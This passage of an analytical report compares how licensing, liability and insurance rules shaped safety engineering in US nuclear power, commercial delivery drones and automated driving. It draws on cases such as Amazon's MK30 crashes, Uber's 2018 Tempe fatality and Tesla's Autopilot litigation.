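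Fear of losing the whole industry is a better explanation. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote a utility's chief executive telling other utility executives at the time that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Another accident could have led the public and politicians to close every plant, and electricity customers had alternatives, so the companies would have been at risk under almost any liability rule.

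Insurance later helped give INPO its power. After the accident, the NRC required every operator to insure against the cost of cleaning up its own site, and the minimum cover is now $1.06 billion. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities, currently sells that cover. Its members must join INPO, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which recommends the nuclear model for AI developers. INPO membership is therefore only nominally voluntary, since a plant needs it to get the insurance that its licence requires. INPO can also threaten to involve the regulator. In one case Trout describes, INPO sent a utility's board and the NRC the warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

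Plants became more reliable. Taylor and Wolak report that they produced less than 50 per cent of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010. This is weaker evidence about safety, because a plant can run well for years with a serious hidden fault. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, despite years of inspections by the NRC and INPO. Several overlapping changes could explain the improvement, including new rules, probabilistic risk assessment, experience and peer inspection, and the national average does not show how much each contributed.

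### The dispute over the cap

Critics of the cap call it an unjustified subsidy, because companies don't have to insure against the worst accidents they could cause. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026) argues that markets should determine both insurance and safety. Soon after Three Mile Island, Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* proposed that Congress abolish both the NRC and Price-Anderson and let an organisation answering to the insurers set safety standards.

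Defenders of the limit reply that without it there would have been little insurance and perhaps no industry. The American Nuclear Society credits the Act with prompting insurers to pool their resources. This gives the Act too much credit, because the pools formed in the spring of 1956, more than a year before it passed, according to *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an actuarial paper from the period. Insurers may have been expecting a law, though. Their $60 million was four times the largest amount they had offered any other American industry, but it was small compared with the possible harm.

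The case that suppliers needed protection is stronger. They told Congress in 1957 and at later renewals that they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit on liability. They had an obvious interest in getting one, but the industry's slow start after 1954 supports their claim. Insurers also say that the cap and channelling let them commit more money, because they don't have to worry about paying under many suppliers' policies for the same accident. They raised the coverage they offered from $140 million to $160 million even after the Three Mile Island accident.

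It is harder to establish whether the cap makes operators less careful. Trout points out that a company's wealth already limits what it can pay, so a cap well above that wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, can increase what victims receive. Japan's law sets no limit on an operator's liability, but this did not lead the owner of the Fukushima plant to protect it against a tsunami like the one that struck in 2011. The government had to help pay the damages, which the Congressional Research Service says have exceeded $90 billion. One accident can't show that caps are harmless, but this one shows that unlimited liability may achieve little when the company cannot pay.

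### Separating the licence from the liability rule

The evidence that licensing changed engineering is fairly direct. Engineers had to calculate the effects of specified accidents, and the regulator could refuse a licence if the cooling or containment was inadequate. The liability rules clearly helped bring companies into the industry, but their effect on design is much less certain. Premiums depend mainly on a reactor's size and location, and no American accident has cost enough to draw on the pool.

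Comparing reactors from before and after 1957 would not separate the two effects. Hardly any commercial designs existed before then, and the Price-Anderson Act also changed licensing by requiring an expert committee to review each power reactor and publish its report.

Small reactors could provide a better comparison. The NRC must license them too, but those below 100 megawatts stay outside the industry pool. The American company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. Under the rules that the Congressional Research Service describes, a single policy of at most $74 million would cover the whole plant, and total liability would stop at $560 million. One conventional reactor with the same output would need $500 million of insurance and would have to join the industry pool. Doane (2021), in *2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act*, acknowledged that this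 difference might be inequitable and concluded that the NRC could correct it without a new statute. If the difference remains when such plants are built, it may show whether operators with less liability take fewer precautions beyond those their licences require.

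## Commercial drones: a regulator with early authority and late rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, had authority over aircraft decades before camera drones went on sale. But its rules were written for aircraft with a pilot on board, and it had no general rules for small commercial drones until 2016. In early December 2026 it still had none for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which delivery businesses need. For years, engineers knew which agency to ask but did not know in advance what it would accept.

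| Date | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction settled | November 2014 | An appeal ruling confirmed that the FAA's powers over aircraft, which date from 1958, cover small drones |
| Safety standard usable | August 2016 for flights within sight; not yet for routine flights beyond it | The FAA's Part 107 took effect in 2016; it proposed Part 108, for longer flights, in August 2025 |
| Liability settled | Never specifically for drones | Ordinary state injury law applies, mostly negligence, though a few states hold aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground |
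| Large-scale deployment | About 2015 to 2018 for small drones; delivery is still local | The FAA's drone register passed a million entries in January 2018, most of them hobbyists |

### Is a foam glider an aircraft?

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a foam glider with a camera around the University of Virginia to make a promotional video. The FAA fined him $10,000 for careless or reckless flying, alleging that he had flown the glider through a tunnel with moving cars and straight at a person who had to dodge. In March 2014 an administrative judge dismissed the case. He reasoned that if a model plane counted as an aircraft, the FAA could regulate paper planes too, and that the agency's 2007 notice against commercial drone flights was a non-binding policy statement.

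The FAA appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA penalties. The Board reversed the decision in November 2014. Federal law defines an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air", which covers a foam glider. Pirker later settled for $1,100 without admitting fault.

The ruling confirmed that the FAA could punish dangerous flying, but a company that wanted to fly safely still had no standard to follow. Cities also tested how far the FAA's jurisdiction extended. In 2017 a federal judge struck down parts of an ordinance in Newton, Massachusetts, that banned low flights over private land without the owner's permission. States and cities keep their powers over trespass, privacy and land use, so some disputes about low-altitude flights remain unresolved.

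Congress had meanwhile told the FAA to integrate drones into the national airspace. It first did so in 2012, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, and set a deadline of September 2015. The same statute barred the FAA from making new rules for hobbyists' model aircraft. For several years, therefore, the law was stricter with a roofer who used a drone to photograph a client's roof than with a neighbour who flew the same drone over it for fun.

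Until it had a rule for commercial drones, the FAA gave businesses permission to fly one at a time. In September 2014 it granted its first exemptions under the 2012 Act to film companies. They needed relief from rules such as the requirement to carry a flight manual on board, which serves little purpose when nobody is aboard. In return, they had to use licensed pilots, keep the drone in sight, fly only over closed sets and inspect it before each flight. By the time Part 107 took effect in August 2016, the FAA had granted more than 5,000 exemptions.

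Part 107 replaced most of them with a few general limits. The drone had to weigh less than 55 pounds and normally stay below 400 feet, within the pilot's sight and away from bystanders. The pilot had to pass a written test, but the drone needed no design approval. In 2021 the FAA amended the rule to allow some flights over people and at night.

Anyone who wanted to exceed Part 107's limits could apply for a waiver, but Part 107 does not allow the FAA to waive the line-of-sight rule for a company that carries other people's goods for pay. Delivery companies therefore had to become certified air carriers under rules meant for small charter airlines, and then obtain exemptions from the provisions written for aircraft with a crew on board.

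### What engineers did to get permission

A waiver applicant had to describe the flight, explain how it could hurt someone and show what would prevent that. This was a small safety case, and it gave companies a reason to build hardware that Part 107 did not otherwise require.

In 2019 the FAA gave the construction company Hensel Phelps a waiver to fly a drone over people. The drone had a parachute that met a new industry standard, which required the manufacturer to deploy the parachute repeatedly in flight under simulated failures. The FAA invited other applicants to use the same standard, so the testing could support other waivers too.

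For flights beyond the pilot's sight, engineers also had to find another way to detect nearby aircraft. Some companies used radio receivers that pick up the position signals many aircraft broadcast. Others added cameras or microphones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast these signals. Before Amazon received permission for such flights in 2024, it demonstrated its detect-and-avoid system to FAA inspectors using planes, a helicopter and a hot-air balloon.

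Some makers sought approval of the design itself. From 2020 the FAA offered them a "durability and reliability" route, in which they had to fly the drone for a set number of hours across its intended conditions without any failure that caused a crash, a loss of control or a flight outside the permitted area. They also had to show that the drone could cope with specific faults, such as a failed motor or a lost radio link. Matternet, a maker of small delivery drones, received the first such certificate in September 2022, after about four years.

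Engineers can use these flight hours to estimate an upper limit on a drone's crash rate. If a drone crashes at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it flies *T* hours without crashing is *e^(−rT)*, which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. After 300 hours without a crash, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 100 hours. To show a rate below one in 100,000 hours with the same confidence, they would need 300,000 crash-free hours, or ten drones flying day and night for more than three years. A software update can also make the earlier hours much less informative by changing how the drone behaves.

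Remote identification came from a general rule instead of waivers. Since 2024 the FAA has enforced the rule, which requires most drones to broadcast an identity, their position and the location of the operator or take-off point. Like a number plate, the broadcast helps police find a careless operator but doesn't prevent a crash.

The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, began programming no-fly zones around airports into its products in 2013, although American law did not require it. In January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. Customers and the fear of a scandal can evidently lead a company to build safety features that the law does not require, but the company can remove them whenever it likes.

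### Amazon's MK30

Amazon's current delivery drone, the MK30, is one of the better-documented drones approved under the case-by-case system. It weighs up to 82 pounds, which is over the Part 107 weight limit. It takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises on its wings at up to 73 mph, and drops packages from about 13 feet. After FAA approval, it began deliveries in Arizona and Texas in November 2024, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

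On 16 December 2024 Amazon was testing new software on two MK30 drones at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. One was 217 feet up when its software registered a landing and switched off the propellers. Four minutes later, the same happened to the other at 183 feet. The NTSB gave the probable cause of one crash as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the Board's record.

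The previous model, the MK27, detected landings with three sensors. One was a lidar, which measures height by bouncing laser light off the ground. The other two were "squat switches", metal prongs under the drone that push in when they touch something. The software registered a landing only if at least two of the three sensors indicated one. A single false lidar reading at 217 feet would not have been enough, because neither switch would have been pressed.

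Amazon left the prongs off the MK30. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that a backup sensor might have prevented the crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). One of them suggested that Amazon made the change because it had designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens and the MK30 to stay in the air. But the MK30 still has to land at its base, and the first drone was trying to land there when it fell.

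Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume the old system would have prevented the crashes, that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors. Bloomberg also reported that rain had caused faulty lidar readings, but FLYING notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The software fault is therefore better established than its trigger.

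The crashes happened at a test range, before the new software reached customers, but the FAA had allowed the MK30 into commercial service without the prongs a month earlier. FAA documents described the drone as having "redundancy for critical systems", which doesn't specify whether one bad reading could stop the motors.

In January 2025 Amazon voluntarily paused deliveries, saying that dust in Arizona could also disturb the altitude readings. On 12 March the FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system. Amazon said it now used several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident, and it resumed deliveries in April. It had restored redundancy without bringing back the prongs. This was a cheaper change to a finished design, the sort of late fix the economic models would predict.

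Engineers at Pendleton tested how the MK30 drone makes an emergency landing by putting a cart in the landing area and flying another drone overhead to force the MK30 down. The MK30 struck the cart, came to rest, took off again without a command and crashed, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Testing with a deliberate obstacle at a range is a good way to find such a fault.

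#### A crane, then cables

On 1 October 2025 an Amazon MK30 drone hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area from rooftops in the morning and around midday. That morning they finished at about 6:58 and saw nothing in the way. Workers put the crane up between 7:30 and 8:00, and the drone flew into it at 9:49, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a website that republishes the Board's records. The planned route was at about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the crane's tip was at 197.

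A second MK30 hit the same crane while the operator was still working out what had happened. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to a systemic problem. The scan left a gap of several hours, neither drone avoided the crane by itself, and the first collision did not stop the second drone in time. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that Amazon resumed flights within days, after adding visual inspections for moving obstacles such as cranes. An extra inspection belongs at the bottom of the Defense Department's ranking of remedies, with procedures and training.

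Another company's cargo drone, a Pyka Pelican, had a similar weakness. The flight planners had missed a tree about 15 feet taller than its neighbours, and the drone hit it. NTSB Reports (2026) notes that the aircraft had no lidar or similar sensor, which could have detected the tree and made the drone abort the landing.

In November 2025 an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing away from a customer's garden. It landed safely, and Amazon reported the incident to the authorities and paid for the repair. The FAA looked into it, but the NTSB considered it too minor to investigate. In February 2026 another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and Amazon again arranged repairs, according to AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*.

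An Amazon delivery drone crashed near Detroit on 20 November 2026 after delivering a bottle of shampoo (Jackson and Cooper, 2026, *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*). It had struck a fibre-optic cable while climbing and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. If that account is right, the Waco incident was a fairly precise warning of this kind of accident. The FAA is investigating.

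None of these accidents caused a reported injury, and Amazon has been willing to pay for small repairs, so courts have had little to decide. The NTSB does not determine liability, and federal law bars the use of its conclusions as evidence in a damages claim, although its factual reports may be admissible. This rule should make companies franker with investigators, but it also means that someone hurt by a drone would have to prove the company's carelessness largely from other evidence.

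### What Part 108 would change

Congress told the FAA in 2024 to write a rule for flights beyond visual line of sight. The agency missed its first deadline and published the proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. The final rule was due 16 months later, on 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the rule since 10 July and had not released it by 3 December.

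Under the proposal, a maker would test its drone against FAA-accepted industry standards and then submit a declaration of compliance. The FAA could reject the declaration, but it would not examine the design as deeply as it does for a passenger aircraft. This is closer to the self-certification of American cars than to European type approval, though a carmaker does not have to wait for an agency to accept its declaration. The proposal's effect would depend on what the standards required. If one of them prohibited any single sensor from stopping the motors in flight, the question about the MK30's landing sensors would have a public answer.

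Part 108 would also move responsibility from the pilot to the company. Part 107 makes a named remote pilot responsible for each flight, which makes little sense when software flies dozens of drones and a person only watches a screen. Under the proposal, the company would hold a permit or, for larger operations, a certificate that also requires a formal safety management system. A delivery company with a permit could fly up to 100 drones of no more than 55 pounds each, so the MK30, which exceeds that weight, would need a certificate. The company would answer to the FAA for the operation, while injury claims would stay under state law.

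The most disputed part is which aircraft must yield. Today a small drone must yield to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to the drone in some places. Ryan lists exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

A drone's engineering depends heavily on which aircraft it must avoid. If it has to avoid only aircraft that broadcast, it can use a fairly simple radio receiver. If it must also avoid a crop-spraying plane that doesn't broadcast, it needs cameras, radar or microphones, and software that can recognise the plane in time. The FAA's proposal would move some of that burden to the plane's pilot, who could either buy a transmitter or try to spot a small drone while flying just above a field. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule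 for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) objects that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this issue, and Congress's audit office later found gaps in the agency's planning for preventing collisions.

### Europe puts a score on the risk

European regulators faced the same lack of standards but gave applicants a common method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by an international group of aviation authorities. It applies to flights that are too risky for the simplest European rules but not risky enough to need full aircraft certification. An operator scores the danger to people on the ground and the chance of meeting other aircraft. A table combines the two scores into a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator must provide.

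Suppose a company wants to use a drone two metres across that cruises at 30 metres per second, roughly the size and speed of a winged delivery drone. The drone's parachute has passed independent tests, and the company is considering a farmland route and a suburban one. Under the 2024 version of SORA, the scores are as follows.

| | Farmland | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 30 | 2,000 |
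| Ground risk class | 4 | 6 |
| Ground risk class with the parachute | 3 | 5 |
| Air risk class (a is lowest, d highest) | b | c |
| Level without the parachute | III | V |
| Level with the parachute | II | IV |

Each point of ground risk represents roughly a tenfold change in danger, so a parachute that makes a crash about ten times less harmful removes one point. The target for how often the operator may lose control is about once in 100 flight hours at level II, once in 10,000 at level IV and once in 100,000 at level V. Proving the suburban target through flight testing alone would take the company about 30,000 trouble-free hours with the parachute and 300,000 without it. The parachute also changes the legal route, because the European regulator expects a type certificate at level V but only a narrower check of the design at level IV.

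An American waiver applicant might fit the same parachute and get a similar result, but it would have to ask the FAA first. With SORA, engineers can work out how much a safety device will count while they are still designing the aircraft. In the toy example of the backup sensor, a clear rule had the most influence at this stage.

A score can still make an operation seem safer than it is. The operator has to estimate how many people are below and how good its own evidence is, and national authorities may judge the same application differently. The score also doesn't reflect every hazard. The crane in Tolleson, Arizona, would not have changed the population density or the air traffic, so dealing with it would still have depended on the operator's procedures, as it actually did.

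### Careful engineering, slow learning

The argument for waivers is that they made companies do safety work they might have skipped. To get permission, a company had to consider a particular flight in a particular place and offer a safeguard, such as a tested parachute or a way of detecting aircraft. Waivers also let the FAA start with easy cases. If the agency had written a detailed rule in 2012, the rule would probably have been for remotely piloted hobby aircraft, and engineers might now be seeking exemptions from it.

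The drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, however, argues in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that the patchwork of waivers and exemptions limited the size of operations and slowed innovation. AUVSI has an obvious interest in easier permission, but the MK30's history gives its argument some support. Amazon found the dust problem only after it began flying in the Arizona desert, and it learned about cranes and garden cables from flying in towns. More flights under close monitoring might have revealed these problems sooner, but they would also have exposed people on the ground to risk without their consent.

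Some companies developed their delivery services abroad. Zipline, an American start-up, began delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016 and became a certified air carrier in the United States only in 2022. Alphabet's Wing built up much of its early experience in Australia. The two companies have together made more than 2 million deliveries worldwide, according to FLYING. American regulators could use the evidence from those flights, although people in other countries had taken the early risks.

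The process also favours companies that can afford to wait. Even changing Amazon's permissions to allow more MK30 testing at Pendleton counted as a "major federal action" that needed an environmental assessment, according to the FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025). Amazon can pay consultants to write one, but a small company may run out of money before it gets approval. Zipline was a start-up and got through, but it was well funded and had somewhere else to fly.

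It is hard to say whether waivers made drones safer overall. Amazon does not regularly publish how many flights the MK30 makes, so nobody outside the company and its regulators can calculate its crash rate. The case for waivers is strongest where they produced evidence others could reuse, as with the parachute standard. When the FAA accepted one company's design on terms outsiders could not check, the next applicant learned very little from the approval, which makes the case much weaker.

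## Automated driving in the United States: deployment under older rules

A self-driving car needs no federal approval in the United States if it meets standards that regulators wrote with human drivers in mind, whereas an American company needs the FAA's permission to fly a delivery drone beyond its operator's sight. Some states require a permit for self-driving cars, and others require very little. Millions of cars with automated features reached the road under these rules, and Congress has still not passed a statute on automated driving.

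| Date | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction settled | 1966 for vehicle design; from 2011 for road use, state by state | Congress gave the federal government power over vehicle safety in 1966, and Nevada passed the first state law on automated driving in 2011; the boundary between the two is still in dispute |
| Safety standard usable | Not yet | No federal standard tests how well an automated system drives; a voluntary one, UL 4600, dates from 2020 |
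| Liability settled | Never specifically for automated driving | State injury law applies; a jury first found Tesla's Autopilot defective in August 2025, and Tesla appealed |
| Large-scale deployment | Late 2010s for driver assistance; about 2024 to 2026 for robotaxis | Tesla released Autopilot in 2015 and had about 2 million cars with it on American roads by 2023; Waymo's robotaxis spread to more than a dozen areas by 2026 |

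### One agency for the car, fifty states for the driver

NHTSA sets the standards to which carmakers certify their vehicles, while the states license drivers, write traffic laws and set insurance requirements. This division is simple when a person is driving, because the vehicle and the driver are separate. Driving software is both part of the car and its driver, so both levels of government have a claim to regulate it.

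NHTSA's strongest power here is the recall. The agency can require a manufacturer to fix a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if the car meets every standard. It can therefore act against unsafe driving software without first setting a standard for it, but usually only after something has gone wrong on the road.

State law governs injury claims. Federal standards sometimes preempt such claims, but NHTSA has no standard for automated driving that could do so. A company can therefore meet every federal requirement and still lose in court over a feature that no regulator asked for.

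The older standards also affect the hardware. Waymo's Jaguars comply without a waiver because they still have a steering wheel and pedals, though nobody uses these in service.

The main federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case for each automated driving system. They could certify these safety cases themselves, according to Smart Cities Dive. States could no longer ban the sale of a system that has a safety case, according to the law firm Sidley in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Brooks (2026) testified against the draft, objecting that it would allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation, and with less crash reporting than NHTSA already requires.

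The bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February, as Briceno (2026) reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in committee. The committee's chairman had linked the bill's timetable to that of a large transportation bill due by 30 September, but in mid-November campaigners were still urging Democrats to abandon the transportation bill, according to Wilson (2026) in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

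In July 2026 the federal government was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Later that month a California congressman proposed national procedures for robotaxis encountering emergency crews, according to Maxwell's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (2026). Both efforts followed incidents involving cars already in service.

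### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path |
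|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

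The sensors detected her early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which together would have shown a person walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

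When the software finally predicted a collision, it waited one second before braking. Uber's engineers had programmed this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave the operator no warning. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

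The car was travelling at 43 mph when the delay began and hit Herzberg at 39. Had it instead braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at under 20 mph, by a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force. But the system also limited how abruptly braking could increase, which would have prevented most of that reduction.

The Volvo also had its own automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

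That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she had looked down towards the centre console about a third of the time. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

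Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, it found violations, and in less than a year it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads.

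#### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the Tempe crash and resumed nine months later with a substantially different system. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. Uber also removed the braking delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a collision it couldn't avoid. In Uber's simulation of the crash with the revised software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

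Within months, Uber's engineers also got Volvo's braking system to work alongside their own, by moving their radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would have priority. Uber had previously switched off Volvo's system because the two conflicted. Uber put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and created a safety department independent of the development team. It now tested at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

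No new rule forced Uber to make these changes. NHTSA had invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them, and Uber sent its first only after the crash. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. Its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, when the company had already stopped. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the self-assessments and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review a company's safety plan before allowing it to test.

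In such a review, someone outside the project could have noticed on paper that the car would not brake for one second, that Volvo's system was off, and that the only remaining protection was a person with little to do. For its most severe hazard, Uber had relied on procedures and training, the remedies the Defense Department ranks lowest.

A permit requirement alone might not have been enough, though. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona. Uber obtained a California permit a few months later, but by then it could test in Arizona without one.

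The consequences fell mostly on the operator. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Driver assistance: a human to blame

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains legally responsible for the car. Most states require no special permit for such a system, and if the car crashes, the manufacturer can argue that the driver wasn't paying attention.

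Carmakers responded differently to this position. General Motors launched Super Cruise in 2017 with a camera that checked whether the driver was looking at the road, and allowed hands-free driving only on divided highways that the company had mapped. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on many other roads and checked their attention mainly by measuring force on the steering wheel, so a driver could pass the check by resting a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that carmakers find better ways to monitor drivers and restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not adopt the restriction.

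In 2021 Tesla began using the cabin camera in some models to monitor drivers. In December 2023 it recalled about 2 million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks when a driver turned Autopilot on away from a highway, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Drivers could still use Autopilot away from highways. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing.

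The recall fits the prediction that law arriving after deployment produces mostly warnings, but engineering cost can't be the whole reason. Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads with a fairly inexpensive software change. The main cost would have been commercial, because the change would have taken away a feature that customers had paid for and used. Following a late rule can therefore be expensive even when the product is easy to change.

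Recalls can change how a car drives itself. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with its more advanced "Full Self-Driving" software, partly because they could roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane.

#### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida dropped his phone and reached for it while Autopilot was on. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The Tesla ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

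In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a crash involving Autopilot. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School. Lawyers told Law360 that the verdict was the first to find Autopilot defective. Two California juries had cleared Tesla in earlier Autopilot cases.

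The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot where the crash happened, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). It also warns that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms, the same worry that led Uber to delay its braking.

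The Chamber is right that few cars had these features, though Super Cruise had offered a version of the first two since 2017. It is less clear whether they would have helped. A driver who could not use Autopilot on that road might still have reached for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, or he might have kept his eyes on the road because he knew he was driving. The jury evidently thought that Autopilot had contributed to the risk.

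The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions*, 2026). In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

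The verdict came more than six years after the crash, too late to explain Tesla's driver-monitoring camera or the 2023 recall, though fear of such a verdict might have contributed to both. Blaming the driver may no longer fully protect a manufacturer, even when the driver was mostly at fault. If the appeals court reverses the verdict, engineers will again be unsure how much protection that defense provides.

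### Robotaxis: nobody at the wheel

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, gave up on driver assistance early. In 2013 Google let employees try a system that drove on highways while they supervised it. Cameras showed them putting on make-up, using their phones and falling asleep, so the company decided to build a car that never needed a person to take over. No legal rule prompted this decision, but it meant that Waymo would have no driver to blame for a crash.

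Waymo therefore also needed its own way to decide when a car was safe enough. Its *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes a safety case whose main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Engineers look for hazards in the equipment (such as a failed sensor), the car's driving (such as turning across a cyclist) and the service around it (such as a passenger getting out into traffic). They set acceptance criteria for each release, collect evidence and estimate the remaining risk. The work continues after launch, because experience on the road may contradict the original estimate.

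Part of the evidence comes from simulated crashes. In 2022 Waymo compared its software with a model of a human driver who is always alert and looking at the hazard. In reconstructions of serious crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. The comparison is demanding because few real drivers are always alert, but Waymo designed both the test and the model driver.

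Waymo has published its method and many of its studies, but not the complete safety case with the evidence for every claim. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the method is sensible more easily than whether the evidence supports the claims.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design. Engineers must make claims about safety, support them with argument and evidence, and work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes. For example, an engineer who claims that a car avoids pedestrians would need to explain what happens when someone crosses outside a crosswalk. Someone independent of the design team must assess the case, and the company must track measurements that could later prove a claim wrong.

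An engineer can check a safety case against the standard, but two companies could both follow it and accept very different levels of risk. No federal rule requires them to use it, and no agency decides whether the risk they accept is too high.

#### How Cruise lost its permit

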